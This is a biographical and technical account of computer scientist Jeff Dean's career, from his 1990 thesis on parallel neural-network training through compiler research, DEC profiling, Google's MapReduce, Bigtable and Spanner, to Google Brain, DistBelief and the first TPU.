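# Jeff Dean: career and work, from compiler research to Google's chief scientist and Discovery Loop

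## Education, compiler research and the DEC laboratory, 1990 to 1999

Jeffrey Dean (born 1968) is an American computer scientist who spent 27 years at Google. He helped design the software behind its search engine, co-founded its neural network group, Google Brain, and became the company's chief scientist in 2023. He left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering (Fortune, 2026). By December it had a founding team of 43 people and $1.2 billion in seed money, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

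Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990 and did not return to them for about two decades. In between, he worked on making software run fast, first on one machine and later on thousands.

### Training a network on 32 processors

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and correcting them against examples with known answers.

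The standard way to make those corrections is back-propagation. The program runs an example forward through the layers and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A useful network needs many passes over many examples, so training it takes a lot of arithmetic.

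Dean first learned about neural networks as a senior at the University of Minnesota, in one section of a course on parallel computing, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He needed an honors thesis, and dividing a neural network's arithmetic among many processors made a good subject. Vipin Kumar supervised it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Silicon Valley ‘Rock Star’ and CS&E Alumnus Jeff Dean Makes Cover*. The thesis had a few pages of text and about 30 pages of C code, and it compared two ways of training a network on a 32-processor hypercube, in which each processor was wired directly to five others.

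Dean's name for one of them was pattern partitioning; the usual name today is data parallelism. Every processor holds a complete copy of the network and takes a share of the examples. This works because the error on a whole training set is the sum of the errors on the single examples, so the corrections add up too:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial E_p}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the total error, $E_p$ is the error on example $p$, and $w$ is any one weight. If there are 3,200 examples, each of the 32 processors computes the terms for 100 of them. The machine then adds the partial sums, and every copy of the network makes the same change to its weights.

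Model parallelism splits the network instead. Each processor holds a different part of it, and the examples pass through the processors in sequence. While one processor runs the second part of the network on one example, the processor before it can start the first part on the next example.

The choice between data and model parallelism depends mostly on memory and communication. With data parallelism, processors communicate little because they can work through a whole batch before combining results, but the full network has to fit on each one. Model parallelism removes that limit but requires processors to exchange numbers for every example. The computer scientist Tia Newhall, who later designed a training method for clusters of ordinary workstations, chose to copy the whole neural network to each machine because splitting it would have required too much communication per example over slow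 connections. According to Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018), Dean found that the speedup from pattern partitioning improved as the network and the training data grew. This is consistent with the role of communication, since a processor with more examples does more arithmetic between exchanges.

Parallel training predated Dean's thesis. In 1989, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues described back-propagation on a far larger machine, a Connection Machine with 64K processors that made 40 million weight updates per second. The thesis is interesting mainly for its side-by-side comparison and for how Dean used it much later.

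Dean told Patel that at the time he expected 32 processors to be enough to train "really awesome neural nets", but he was off by a factor of about a million. Neural networks in 1990 could solve toy problems that other methods could not, but real problems required faster hardware and larger data sets. Dean recalled in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he used both methods from the thesis again when he returned to neural networks at Google in late 2011.

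### From AIDS forecasts to compilers

After graduating, Dean went to Geneva. In 1990 and 1991 he worked for the World Health Organization's Global Programme on AIDS, writing software for statistical modeling and forecasting of the HIV pandemic, according to ACM (2013), the professional society for computing. The job grew out of a high school internship at the US Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta. His school had first found him a post loading tapes at an insurance company, but he looked for something closer to programming.

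The programmer Edward Yang, writing as ezyang (2012), reported in the student magazine *ACM XRDS* that a statistics package Dean wrote in high school ran some functions 26 times faster than commercial equivalents. Yang also traced the subject of Dean's doctorate to his work at the WHO. In a graduate course at the University of Washington on optimizing compilers (programs that translate source code into efficient machine instructions), Dean wondered whether a compiler could make the improvements he had made by hand at the WHO.

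Dean joined the research group of Craig Chambers, a professor who had arrived the same year. The group, which had three or four students, wrote a compiler from scratch.

### Dynamic dispatch and what it costs

Chambers's group worked on object-oriented languages, in which programmers organize code into classes. A class describes a kind of object, such as a circle, and the procedures, or methods, that operate on it. A subclass inherits its parent's methods and may override any of them with its own version.

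In a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, Dean (1998) used the call `shape.draw()` as an example. The shape may be a Circle one time and a Square the next, and each class has its own version of `draw`. The program therefore has to choose the version while it runs, based on the object's class. This is called dynamic dispatch, and it lets a programmer add a Triangle class later without changing the code that makes the call.

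*Whole-Program Optimization of Object-Oriented Languages* (Chambers, Dean and Grove, 1996) describes two ways this convenience slows a program. The direct slowdown comes from having to find the right method at each call before jumping to it. The indirect slowdown arises because the compiler doesn't know which method will be called, so it cannot inline the call, or replace it with a copy of the method's body. Inlining reduces a method that only returns a circle's radius to a single memory read, and often simplifies the surrounding code too. Good object-oriented style adds to the slowdown because it favors many small methods that call one another.

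### Looking at the whole program

Dean, Grove and Chambers offered a fairly simple remedy in *Optimization of Object-Oriented Programs Using Static Class Hierarchy Analysis* (1994), which they presented at a conference the following year. Their method, class hierarchy analysis, examines all the classes in a program to find calls with only one possible target.

Chambers and colleagues use an example with eight classes, A to H. Class F inherits a method m from class C, and another method in F, p, calls m on the current object. That object must belong to F or one of its subclasses, a set they write as Cone(F). A compiler that examines one procedure at a time must keep the dynamic dispatch, because another file might define a subclass of F with its own m. Given the complete class hierarchy, the compiler can check every class in Cone(F). No subclass of F overrides m in the example, so the compiler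 can call C's version directly or inline it. Classes outside Cone(F) can override m without changing this result.

One consequence, which surprised even specialists, is that declaring a variable's type does not help a compiler remove dynamic dispatch unless the compiler can see the whole program. A declaration of type F guarantees only that the object's class is in Cone(F), the set of F and its subclasses, which is not enough to choose the method.

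C++ programmers could already avoid this overhead by leaving off the keyword `virtual`, which turns on dynamic dispatch for a method. But this meant deciding in advance that nobody would need to override the method. Dean argued in his 1996 doctoral thesis, *Whole-Program Optimization of Object-Oriented Languages*, that programmers should be free to use dynamic dispatch for everything and let the compiler remove whatever flexibility a particular program does not use.

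The test used five programs in Cecil, a research language that Chambers had designed. Class hierarchy analysis made them 23% to 89% faster than standard optimization did, and their executables were 12% to 21% smaller. The smaller size is surprising, since inlining copies code and can easily make programs bigger. However, Cecil had more room for improvement than C++ because it is a pure object-oriented language, in which even basic operations are messages to objects, so there is far more dispatch to remove.

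### The Vortex compiler

Class hierarchy analysis alone cannot determine which method a call will run if there is more than one possible target, as there often is. If only a few methods are possible, the compiler can insert tests that check the object's class and branch to the right one, a technique that the thesis calls exhaustive class testing. If there are many, it can use measurements from earlier runs. In Dean's newsgroup example, a profile of `shape.draw()` shows 1,000 Rectangles, 10 Circles and 10 Squares. The compiler then produces code that first checks whether the shape is a Rectangle. If it is, as in about 98% of calls, the program runs an inlined copy of the Rectangle method; otherwise it uses ordinary dispatch, which is slower.

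Dean credited this idea to Brad Calder and Dirk Grunwald, who simulated it for C++, and to Urs Hölzle and David Ungar, who built it into a compiler for the language Self. The Washington group extended it by keeping separate counts for different chains of callers, since the same line of code may handle mostly Rectangles when called from one part of a program and mostly Circles when called from another.

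Selective specialization compiles several versions of a method, each for a different set of classes, and uses the profile to decide where the extra copies are worthwhile. With whole-program analysis, adding one class can invalidate code in distant files, so selective recompilation tracks dependencies in detail and recompiles only what the change affects. The thesis also describes inlining trials, in which the compiler inlines a call, optimizes the result, and undoes the inlining if the gain does not justify the extra code. The compiler stores the outcome so that it need not repeat the trial for similar calls.

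The group built all of these techniques into Vortex, a compiler it began in the fall of 1993. Vortex was written in Cecil and compiled its own code from the start of 1994, so its developers encountered any slowness or errors daily. Chambers and colleagues tested the combined techniques on five Cecil programs, the largest of 75,000 lines. Large programs ran more than three times as fast as with optimizations confined to single procedures. Dean also reported substantial improvements for Java, C++ and Modula-3.

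The widely used HotSpot virtual machine for Java still relies on class hierarchy analysis. Java programs can load new classes while they run, so the hierarchy is never final. HotSpot therefore analyzes the classes loaded so far and discards any compiled code that a new class invalidates.

### Finding the lost cycles at DEC

After finishing his doctorate, Dean joined the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) at its Western Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, California. He still studied program speed, but now by measuring programs as they ran on DEC's Alpha processors.

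*Continuous Profiling: Where Have All the Cycles Gone?* (1997) describes a tool for finding where a processor spends its time. Older profilers often measured one program at a time by adding counting code to it, which slowed it down. The DEC tool used counters built into the processor. After roughly every 64,000 clock cycles, a counter interrupted the processor, and the tool recorded which instruction it had reached. This gave more than 5,200 samples a second on a 333-megahertz processor, yet most workloads slowed by only 1% to 3%. Companies could leave the tool running on production machines, where it covered every program and the operating system.

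An instruction may appear in many samples because the program executes it often or because it spends a long time waiting. To distinguish these cases, the tool compared the samples with a model of how long each instruction should take without delays, and estimated both how often the instruction ran and how much time was lost. It then listed likely causes of the delays, such as data missing from the processor's fast cache memory.

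The method worked less well on newer processors, which execute instructions out of their written order and have dozens in progress at once. When an interrupt arrives, the instruction that caused a delay may have already left the processor, and the tool attributes the delay to a nearby instruction. In *ProfileMe* (1997), Dean and four colleagues proposed a hardware fix in which the processor would pick an instruction at random as it entered, track it through every stage, and record how long each stage took and what went wrong.

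The continuous profiling project also brought Dean together with Sanjay Ghemawat, who worked at another DEC laboratory nearby, the Systems Research Center. Both were among the paper's ten authors. Ghemawat was Dean's closest collaborator for the next three decades, and Discovery Loop lists him as one of its four founders.

### From profiles to web links

Another of the ten authors, Monika Henzinger, worked with Dean on web search. DEC's Palo Alto laboratories had built AltaVista, one of the leading search engines of the 1990s. Dean and Henzinger's *Finding Related Pages in the World Wide Web* (1999) described a program that searched using a web page's address instead of a typed query. Given the address of The New York Times, for instance, the program should return other newspapers, such as The Washington Post.

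Their two algorithms used only the links between pages, not the text. Cocitation looks for pages that are often linked to alongside the starting page. If many lists of links include the same two newspapers, for example, the two are probably related. Companion collects the pages around the starting page, including those that link to it and those it links to, and scores each one as a hub and as an authority. A page scores high as a hub if it links to good authorities, and high as an authority if good hubs link to it. Companion repeats the calculation until the scores settle, then returns the best authorities.

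In a user study, Dean and Henzinger compared the first ten results from Companion and Cocitation with those from "What's Related", a Netscape browser feature. Companion returned 73% more relevant pages and Cocitation 51% more, although Netscape's service also used page content and records of which pages people visited. The approach is weak for new or obscure pages that hardly anyone links to.

This was very close to what Google was doing. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had built their search engine around the idea that a link to a page is evidence of its worth. Dean's profiling work was less directly related, but Google had to search an enormous collection of pages in a fraction of a second, and few people knew more than Dean about how programs used processor time. Dean told Patel that he approached the company himself. He joined in 1999, when it had about 25 employees. Henzinger and Ghemawat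 also joined that year, as did Hölzle, whose work on Self had influenced Vortex.

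## Google's search and data systems, 1999 to 2012

When Dean joined Google, the company still ran on code that Page and Brin had written as graduate students. A search engine answers queries from an index, which lists the pages where each word appears, and it has to keep rebuilding that index as the web changes. Google's indexing program took days to run and had to start over if it hit a problem. In October 1999 it stopped working. By March 2000 users were getting results that were five months old, and Page and Brin had promised Yahoo an index ten times as large.

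Some words, such as "mailbox", had vanished from Google's index, and others were out of order. Six engineers set up in a conference room to find the fault. As Somers (2018) recounts in *The Friendship That Made Google Huge*, days of searching the code turned up nothing wrong. Dean and Ghemawat then looked at the index as raw binary digits and found that every misplaced word had a 1 where there should have been a 0. The machines' memory chips were corrupting the data.

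In the standard character code, m is 01101101 and o is 01101111, so changing a single 0 to a 1 turns "mailbox" into "oailbox". The word is then filed under o, and a search for "mailbox" won't find it.

More expensive computers guard against this with memory that stores extra check bits, but Google's early machines lacked such memory. Dean (2010), in *Building Software Systems at Google and Lessons Learned*, recalled that sorting a terabyte of data on them left it "mostly sorted", and that sorting it again left it mostly sorted in another way. The solution was to store a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with each small record. A program reading the record recomputed the checksum and, if the numbers differed, skipped to the next good record. Losing a few records this way is acceptable in a web index but would not be in a bank's accounts.

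Better memory would have prevented the flipped digits but not many other failures. In 2000 Google had about 1,500 machines it had assembled from cheap parts, and only about 1,200 of them worked. Dean later estimated that a typical new cluster had about 1,000 machine failures in its first year, along with thousands of hard drive failures and some 20 incidents in which a whole rack of 40 to 80 machines became unavailable at once. That is almost three machine failures a day, so a program that runs for hours on a thousand machines cannot count on all of them to keep working. Dean concluded that reliability had to come from the software, and once it did, Google could keep buying cheap hardware.

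### Two programmers at one computer

Dean and Ghemawat wrote much of that software together at a single computer. They had started doing this at DEC, where Dean would walk two blocks to Ghemawat's laboratory. Ghemawat usually typed while Dean sat next to him, offering suggestions and objections. Wilson Hsieh, who worked with both on Bigtable and Spanner, described Dean as the one with wild new ideas and quick prototypes, and Ghemawat as the one who built things to last.

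Google eventually made both of them Senior Fellows, Level 11 on its engineering ladder, and as of 2018 nobody else had reached that level. Their contributions are hard to separate, and most of the systems below had other authors too.

### Moving the index into memory

Google's index grew from about 50 million pages to more than a billion in the years around 2000, while traffic rose by roughly 20% a month. To cope, Google divided the index into shards, each covering some of the pages, and kept copies of every shard on several machines. It had to send each query to one copy of every shard, and the machines had to fetch the data from disk. By Dean's figures, moving a disk's read head into position takes about 10 milliseconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as the 100 nanoseconds it takes to access main memory.

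As Google added machines, their combined memory could eventually hold one complete copy of the index. Over four days in 2001, Dean and Ghemawat showed that serving searches from memory was practical. The largest gains came on queries such as "circle of life", whose common words had previously required reading gigabytes from disk.

The change also meant that a query reached thousands of machines instead of dozens, so one that triggered a bug could crash all of them at once. To prevent this, Google first sent each query to one machine, as a "canary request", and passed it to the others only if that machine did not crash. After several crashes, the system rejected the query.

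Google's engineers also changed how the index stored numbers. An index consists mostly of numbers that give word positions, and small numbers need fewer bytes than large ones. A common encoding uses one bit in every byte to mark whether the number continues, which forces the processor to keep testing and branching. The new format put the lengths of four numbers into one byte at the front, and the program looked up that byte in a table to find where each number began. Decoding speed rose from about 180 million to 400 million numbers a second. Dean had done much the same kind of work at DEC.

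### MapReduce

Building the index took many steps, including removing duplicate pages and identifying languages. Each step had to run on many machines because of the amount of data. Dean's example is 20 billion pages of 20 kilobytes each, or 400 terabytes. One computer reading 50 megabytes a second would need about three months to read them, while a thousand computers would need less than three hours. But for every step, Google's programmers were again writing code to divide the work and recover from failures.

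In 2003, during their third rewrite of the indexing system, Dean and Ghemawat separated that shared code from the task. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes their system, in which the programmer writes just two functions, named after operations in the language Lisp. The map function takes a piece of input and produces key-value pairs. The reduce function combines all the values for one key.

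To count words, map produces the pair (word, 1) for every word it reads, and reduce adds up the ones. With two very short documents, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" |
| Map, document 1 | (the, 1), (cat, 1), (sat, 1) |
| Map, document 2 | (the, 1), (dog, 1), (sat, 1) |
| Group by key | cat: 1; dog: 1; sat: 1, 1; the: 1, 1 |
| Reduce | cat 1; dog 1; sat 2; the 2 |

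On a cluster, a program called the master splits the input into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes and gives each piece to a free machine, or worker, as a map task. The worker saves its pairs on its own disk, divided into one file for each reduce task. A formula applied to the word determines which file a pair goes into. Every worker uses the same formula, so all the pairs for "the" go to the same reduce task. That task collects its files from across the cluster, sorts the pairs by key and runs the reduce function.

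MapReduce read its input from the Google File System, which Ghemawat, Howard Gobioff and Shun-Tak Leung described in a 2003 paper. Dean was not an author. The file system split files into 64-megabyte chunks and usually kept three copies of each on different machines. The MapReduce master tried to run each map task on a machine that already had the data, because the network was slow compared with the combined speed of the disks.

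MapReduce recovers from failures simply, by running tasks again. The master contacts every worker regularly, and if one stops responding, it reassigns that worker's unfinished tasks to others. It also reassigns the worker's completed map tasks, because their results were on the lost machine's disk. Completed reduce tasks don't need to be rerun because their results are already in the Google File System. If the map and reduce functions always give the same output for the same input, the final result is the same as in a run without failures.

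A machine that is slow but still working can delay the whole job. Dean and Ghemawat found that a bug had turned off the processor caches on one group of machines, making them more than a hundred times slower. To limit such delays, the master starts a second copy of each unfinished task on another machine near the end of a job and accepts whichever copy finishes first. These backup tasks typically increase the computing used by only a few percent.

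Dean and Ghemawat tested MapReduce by sorting 10 billion records of 100 bytes, about a terabyte, on a cluster of roughly 1,800 machines. The normal run took 891 seconds. Without backup tasks, the sort took 1,283 seconds, or 44% longer. All but five of the reduce tasks were done after 960 seconds, and the last five took another 300. In a third run, they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes partway through, and the sort took 933 seconds, 5% longer than the normal run.

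That last result makes the system look a little better than it should, because the test killed the programs but left the machines working, so the cluster could restart the workers immediately. The tests also ran on a weekend afternoon, when the cluster was mostly idle. Real jobs provide better evidence that failures mattered. In August 2004 the average MapReduce job used 157 machines and lost 1.2 workers, so without automatic recovery a typical job would have been at risk of failing.

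MapReduce spread quickly inside Google. Rewriting one part of the indexing system with it shrank that part from about 3,800 lines of code to 700. According to Dean, the number of monthly jobs rose from 29,000 in August 2004 to almost 4.5 million in May 2010. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella used the published paper to build a free version, which became Hadoop. Facebook and many other companies adopted it.

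### Bigtable

MapReduce is good at reading an enormous collection from start to finish, but many programs need to look up or change one item at a time. Google built Bigtable for them. Chang, Dean and colleagues (2006), in *Bigtable*, define its data model as a map from three labels to a piece of data:

$$(\text{row}, \text{column}, \text{time}) \rightarrow \text{string}$$

The main example in the Bigtable paper is a table of web pages. Each page has a row, and a column called "contents" holds its text. Each site that links to the page has its own column, which holds the words used in the link. Versions are labeled by time, so the table can store the last three copies of a page that the crawler fetched. Most columns are empty in most rows, but the empty cells take up no space because Bigtable stores only the cells that have data.

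Bigtable keeps its rows in alphabetical order, so programmers can choose row names that put related data together. The web table reverses each site's address, storing maps.google.com under com.google.maps, next to Google's other sites. A program that studies one company's pages can then read a single stretch of the table.

A new table begins as one tablet, Bigtable's term for a continuous range of rows. When a tablet grows too large, the system splits it in two, keeping each to about 100 to 200 megabytes by default. Each server handles between ten and a thousand tablets. If a server fails, the master distributes its tablets among the others, which can continue its work because the data and a log of recent changes are in the Google File System.

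Bigtable omitted some features that database users expect. A change to one row happened completely or not at all, but the original system did not guarantee this for changes to several rows. It also treated all data as plain strings, which programs had to interpret themselves. In 2016 ACM's operating systems group added the Bigtable paper to its Hall of Fame, which honors the most influential papers of the previous decade (Kestelyn and Brukman, 2016, *Bigtable paper earns the SIGOPS 2016 Hall of Fame Award*).

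### The database researchers object

Database specialists thought Google was ignoring decades of their work. David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker, who had helped develop parallel databases in the 1980s, called MapReduce "a major step backwards" in their 2008 blog post *MapReduce*.

Much of DeWitt and Stonebraker's criticism was that MapReduce lacked features a conventional database provides. A database enforces a schema, a description of what each field contains, so it can reject bad data. Its users state what they want in a language such as SQL, and the database works out how to get it. MapReduce programmers had to write the procedure themselves and learn the data's structure from other people's code. DeWitt and Stonebraker also pointed out that MapReduce had no indexes, so it had to read every employee's record to find those who earn $10,000, while a database can go almost directly to the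 right records. They added that the basic techniques were not new, since Teradata had for more than 20 years been selling a database that used them.

DeWitt and Stonebraker's objection about uneven data was particularly good. If one key is far more common than the others, the reduce task that receives it takes much longer and delays the whole job. Backup tasks cannot help, because the second copy has just as much work to do. They also had "serious doubts" about how well MapReduce programs could scale, but Google's experience was already strong evidence that they could scale well. In September 2007, four months before their post, Google had run 2.2 million jobs that read about 403,000 terabytes. DeWitt and Stonebraker praised MapReduce's handling of failures and thought database researchers could learn from it.

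In 2009 Andy Pavlo, DeWitt, Stonebraker and four colleagues tested Hadoop against two parallel databases, Vertica and a commercial product they called DBMS-X, on 100 machines. The tasks included searching text and combining records of website visits. Both databases beat Hadoop, as DBMS2 reported in *Stonebraker, DeWitt, et al. compare MapReduce to DBMS*. Averaged over five tasks, DBMS-X was 3.2 times as fast as Hadoop, and Vertica was 2.3 times as fast as DBMS-X. The databases also needed less code, but took longer to set up and load.

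Dean and Ghemawat replied in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2010. They argued that many of the measured slowdowns came from Hadoop or from the way the researchers had used it. The benchmark stored its data as text, which is slow to read, while Google used a compact binary format with a defined structure. MapReduce could also use an index by taking its input from a database or from Bigtable. Loading data into a database could take longer than analyzing it with Hadoop, so it was not worthwhile for data that would be read only once or twice.

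This is a good defense of MapReduce for the work Google built it to do, but a weaker answer to the complaint about programming. On that point, Google moved toward the critics' position. Its engineers built Dremel, which analyzed data with SQL-like queries, and FlumeJava, which let programmers write a whole series of operations and then planned the MapReduce steps for them.

Google also outgrew processing everything in large batches. Adding a few new pages to the search index with MapReduce meant reprocessing the old ones. In 2010 the company moved web indexing to Percolator, a system by Daniel Peng and Frank Dabek. Percolator used Bigtable and updated the index as individual pages changed, which halved the average age of the documents in search results. By 2014 Hölzle was telling developers that Google no longer really used MapReduce. He was offering them Cloud Dataflow, which drew on FlumeJava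 and on MillWheel, a system for processing data as it arrives.

### Spanner and the uncertain clock

Google's own programmers had complained about Bigtable too. Many wanted transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all, that worked across data centers. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) described a database that supported them, along with schemas and an SQL-based query language. The paper had 26 authors, including Ghemawat. The journal version (Corbett and colleagues, 2013) repeated the complaints about Bigtable and cited Stonebraker as having made similar ones.

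The difficult part was putting transactions in order. A user might remove an acquaintance from the list of people who may see a photo album, and then add a private photo. If different data centers handle the two changes, the photo could get an earlier timestamp than the removal. A program that reads the database as it stood between those timestamps would then find the new photo with the old list, and may show the photo to the acquaintance.

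Ordinary clocks cannot prevent this because no two agree exactly. Suppose the first server's clock is 2 milliseconds fast and the second's is 3 milliseconds slow. The first server removes the acquaintance at a true time of 100 milliseconds and stamps the change 102. The second adds the photo at 101 but stamps it 98, so the timestamps place the photo before the removal.

Spanner's clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time. Each data center has machines with GPS receivers or atomic clocks, which tend to fail for different reasons. Each server checks several of these machines every 30 seconds and allows for its own clock drifting by up to 200 microseconds per second. The possible error therefore grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds between checks and averages 4.

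A server gives each transaction a timestamp no earlier than the end of its current interval. It then holds back the result until that timestamp is certainly in the past. With a possible error of 4 milliseconds either way, the example changes as follows:

1. At a true time of 100, the first server's clock reads 102, so its interval is 98 to 106. It stamps the removal 106.
2. The server waits until the start of its interval passes 106. That happens when its clock passes 110, at a true time of 108. Only then does it confirm the removal.
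3. The user adds the photo at 109. The second server's clock reads 106, giving an interval of 102 to 110, and it stamps the photo 110.

The order is now correct, and it would be with any clock errors inside the limit. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two timestamps, the argument is

$$s_1 < t_{\text{commit},1} < t_{\text{start},2} \le s_2$$

where $t_{\text{commit},1}$ is the true time at which the first transaction takes effect and $t_{\text{start},2}$ is the true time at which the second begins. The wait guarantees the first inequality. The second is the assumption that one transaction finished before the other started, and the last holds because the end of an interval is never earlier than the true time.

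The wait in this example is 8 milliseconds, twice the possible error, so more accurate clocks make the database faster. In tests, Corbett and colleagues measured a wait of about 5 milliseconds, much of which can overlap with the 9-millisecond process that keeps copies of the data in agreement. But if a server's clock drifted further than TrueTime allowed for and nobody noticed, transactions could again end up in the wrong order, so Google removes machines with faulty clocks.

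Spanner's first customer was Google's advertising system, which kept five copies of its data across the United States.

### Honors

The National Academy of Engineering elected Dean in 2009, and ACM named him a Fellow the same year, both for his work on large-scale distributed systems, in which many networked computers operate as one. In 2012 he and Ghemawat shared the Mark Weiser Award, which ACM's operating systems group gives for creativity and innovation in that field.

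They also shared the 2012 ACM-Infosys Foundation Award in the Computing Sciences, a prize for early and mid-career computer scientists that ACM later renamed the ACM Prize in Computing. They received it for leading the design of much of the software behind Google's search engine and other services. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected both men in 2016. Dean received the IEEE John von Neumann Medal in 2021 for his work on distributed and artificial intelligence systems.

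## Google Brain, TPUs and TensorFlow, 2011 to 2018

In 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, was leading a neural network project at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative work. Researchers at Stanford had been getting promising results by training networks on large amounts of data, and Ng thought Google's computers could take this much further. Greg Corrado, a neuroscientist who had joined Google the year before, also worked on the project. Dean knew little about neural networks beyond what he had learned for his undergraduate thesis, but he began spending about a day a week on it. The group became Google Brain, with Ng, Corrado and Dean as its founders.

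The project needed infrastructure, and Dean had spent a decade getting thousands of unreliable machines to work on one problem. Even so, Alan Eustace, his manager, thought the project was a waste of Dean's talent, and Ghemawat wondered why someone who built infrastructure was working on it.

### DistBelief

Many researchers already trained networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that are also good at neural network arithmetic. A GPU of the time usually had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, so researchers often shrank their networks or images to fit. Google had plenty of ordinary processors. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, a 2012 paper by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, described DistBelief, the software that let Google train much larger networks on those processors. MapReduce was a poor fit because training consists of a huge number of small steps,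 each starting from the weights the last one produced.

DistBelief used both of the methods that Dean had compared in 1990. With model parallelism, machines exchanged numbers only where a connection in the network crossed from one machine to another. The speedup depended on the network. A speech network with 42 million weights connected every unit to every unit in the next layer, so the machines had a lot to exchange. It ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more slowed it down. An image network with 1.7 billion weights, whose units connected only to nearby ones, ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one.

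That is still a modest gain for 81 machines, so DistBelief added data parallelism, which uses many copies of the network. Its main method for this was Downpour SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) corrects the weights after each small batch of examples instead of after the whole training set. In Downpour, shared machines called parameter servers store the current weights. Each copy fetches the latest weights, works out a correction from one batch and sends it to the servers, which apply it immediately. The copy then starts its next batch without waiting for the others.

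The drawback is that a correction may be out of date when it arrives. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its error is $w^2$, so the best value is 0 and the slope of the error is $2w$. For each correction, the servers subtract 0.1 times the slope. If $w$ starts at 1, two successive corrections from a single copy move it to 0.8 and then to 0.64. If two copies both fetch the weight while it is 1, each sends a correction of 0.2 and the weight ends at 0.6, which is harmless. If 20 copies do the same, the weight ends at −3, further from 0 than it started.

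Dean and his co-authors reduced this danger in two ways. They trained a single copy for a while before starting the others, and they used Adagrad, an existing method that gives each weight its own step size:

$$\eta_{i,K} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{i,j}^2}}$$

Here $\eta_{i,K}$ is the step size for weight $i$ at step $K$, $g_{i,j}$ is the slope the servers received for that weight at step $j$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. A weight that has received steep slopes takes smaller steps from then on. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that little theory showed training without waiting was safe for neural networks, but it worked very well in practice.

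Using Adagrad and 200 copies of the speech network, DistBelief reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. Because DistBelief ran on a large cluster, the result shows that the method was fast, but not that it was economical.

### The cat experiment

DistBelief also made the group's best-known experiment possible. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. Quoc Le, the lead author, was one of Ng's doctoral students. Dean was one of the eight authors.

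They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels. Their network was an autoencoder, which learns by encoding an image and trying to reconstruct it from the code, so the images need no labels. The network had nine layers in three identical stages. In each stage, the first layer detects patterns in small patches of the image, the second pools neighboring results so that small shifts matter less, and the third evens out the contrast.

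Le's network learned separate weights for each position in the image, which is partly why it had a billion weights when other large networks had around 10 million. Some later accounts wrongly call it a convolutional network, a type that uses the same weights at every position. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. DistBelief ran five copies of the network, each split across 169 machines.

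The researchers then showed the trained network 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces, and measured how well each unit's output separated the faces from the other images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. In similar tests, the best unit for cat faces was right about 75% of the time, and the best for human bodies about 77%.

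No one labeled the cats during training, but the researchers found the cat unit by testing units on labeled pictures, and it was a fairly weak detector. The popular story that the network discovered cats by itself therefore needs some qualification. The evidence that the units learned from the videos is stronger. When Le and colleagues removed images with faces from the training set, the best face unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

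They also trained the network with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. With about 22,000 categories to choose from, it picked the right one 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best previous system. A version that skipped the unlabeled training scored 13.6%. So the unlabeled training accounted for about a third of the gain, and the rest came from using a large network and ordinary training with labels.

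### A chip for neural networks

Neural networks soon improved Google's products. In speech recognition they cut word errors by 30%, the biggest gain in 20 years, but running them for everyone would have been very expensive. In 2013 Dean made a rough estimate based on 100 million people using the new speech system for a few minutes a day, according to AI Engineer's *Jeff Dean*, a summary of one of his talks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the projection as three minutes of voice search a day. To meet that demand with ordinary processors, Google would have had to double its data centers.

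Google's engineers had been discussing special chips since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare machines at almost no cost. The speech estimate changed that, and within 15 months Google had designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and installed it in its data centers. Dean helped make the case for the chip, but a large hardware team built it. The TPU paper lists more than 70 authors, including Dean, with Norman Jouppi first.

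The first TPU only ran networks that Google had already trained on other machines. Running a network mostly involves multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Training usually needs precise numbers because it makes many tiny changes to the weights, but a trained network generally still works well with its numbers rounded to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values.

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.4 and weights of 0.503 and −0.248, the exact result is 0.8 × 0.503 − 0.4 × 0.248 = 0.3032. Multiplying all four numbers by 100 and rounding gives 80, 40, 50 and −25. The chip then computes 80 × 50 − 40 × 25 = 3,000, which represents 0.3000. The answer is off by about 1%, but multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

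The main part of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip first loads a weight into every cell. The inputs then move across the grid from the left, one cell per clock tick, while the running totals move down it. Each input passes through 256 cells after a single read from memory. This saves a lot of energy, since reading from a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, at 700 million ticks a second, the top speed is

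$$256 \times 256 \times 2 \times 700\text{ million} \approx 92\text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

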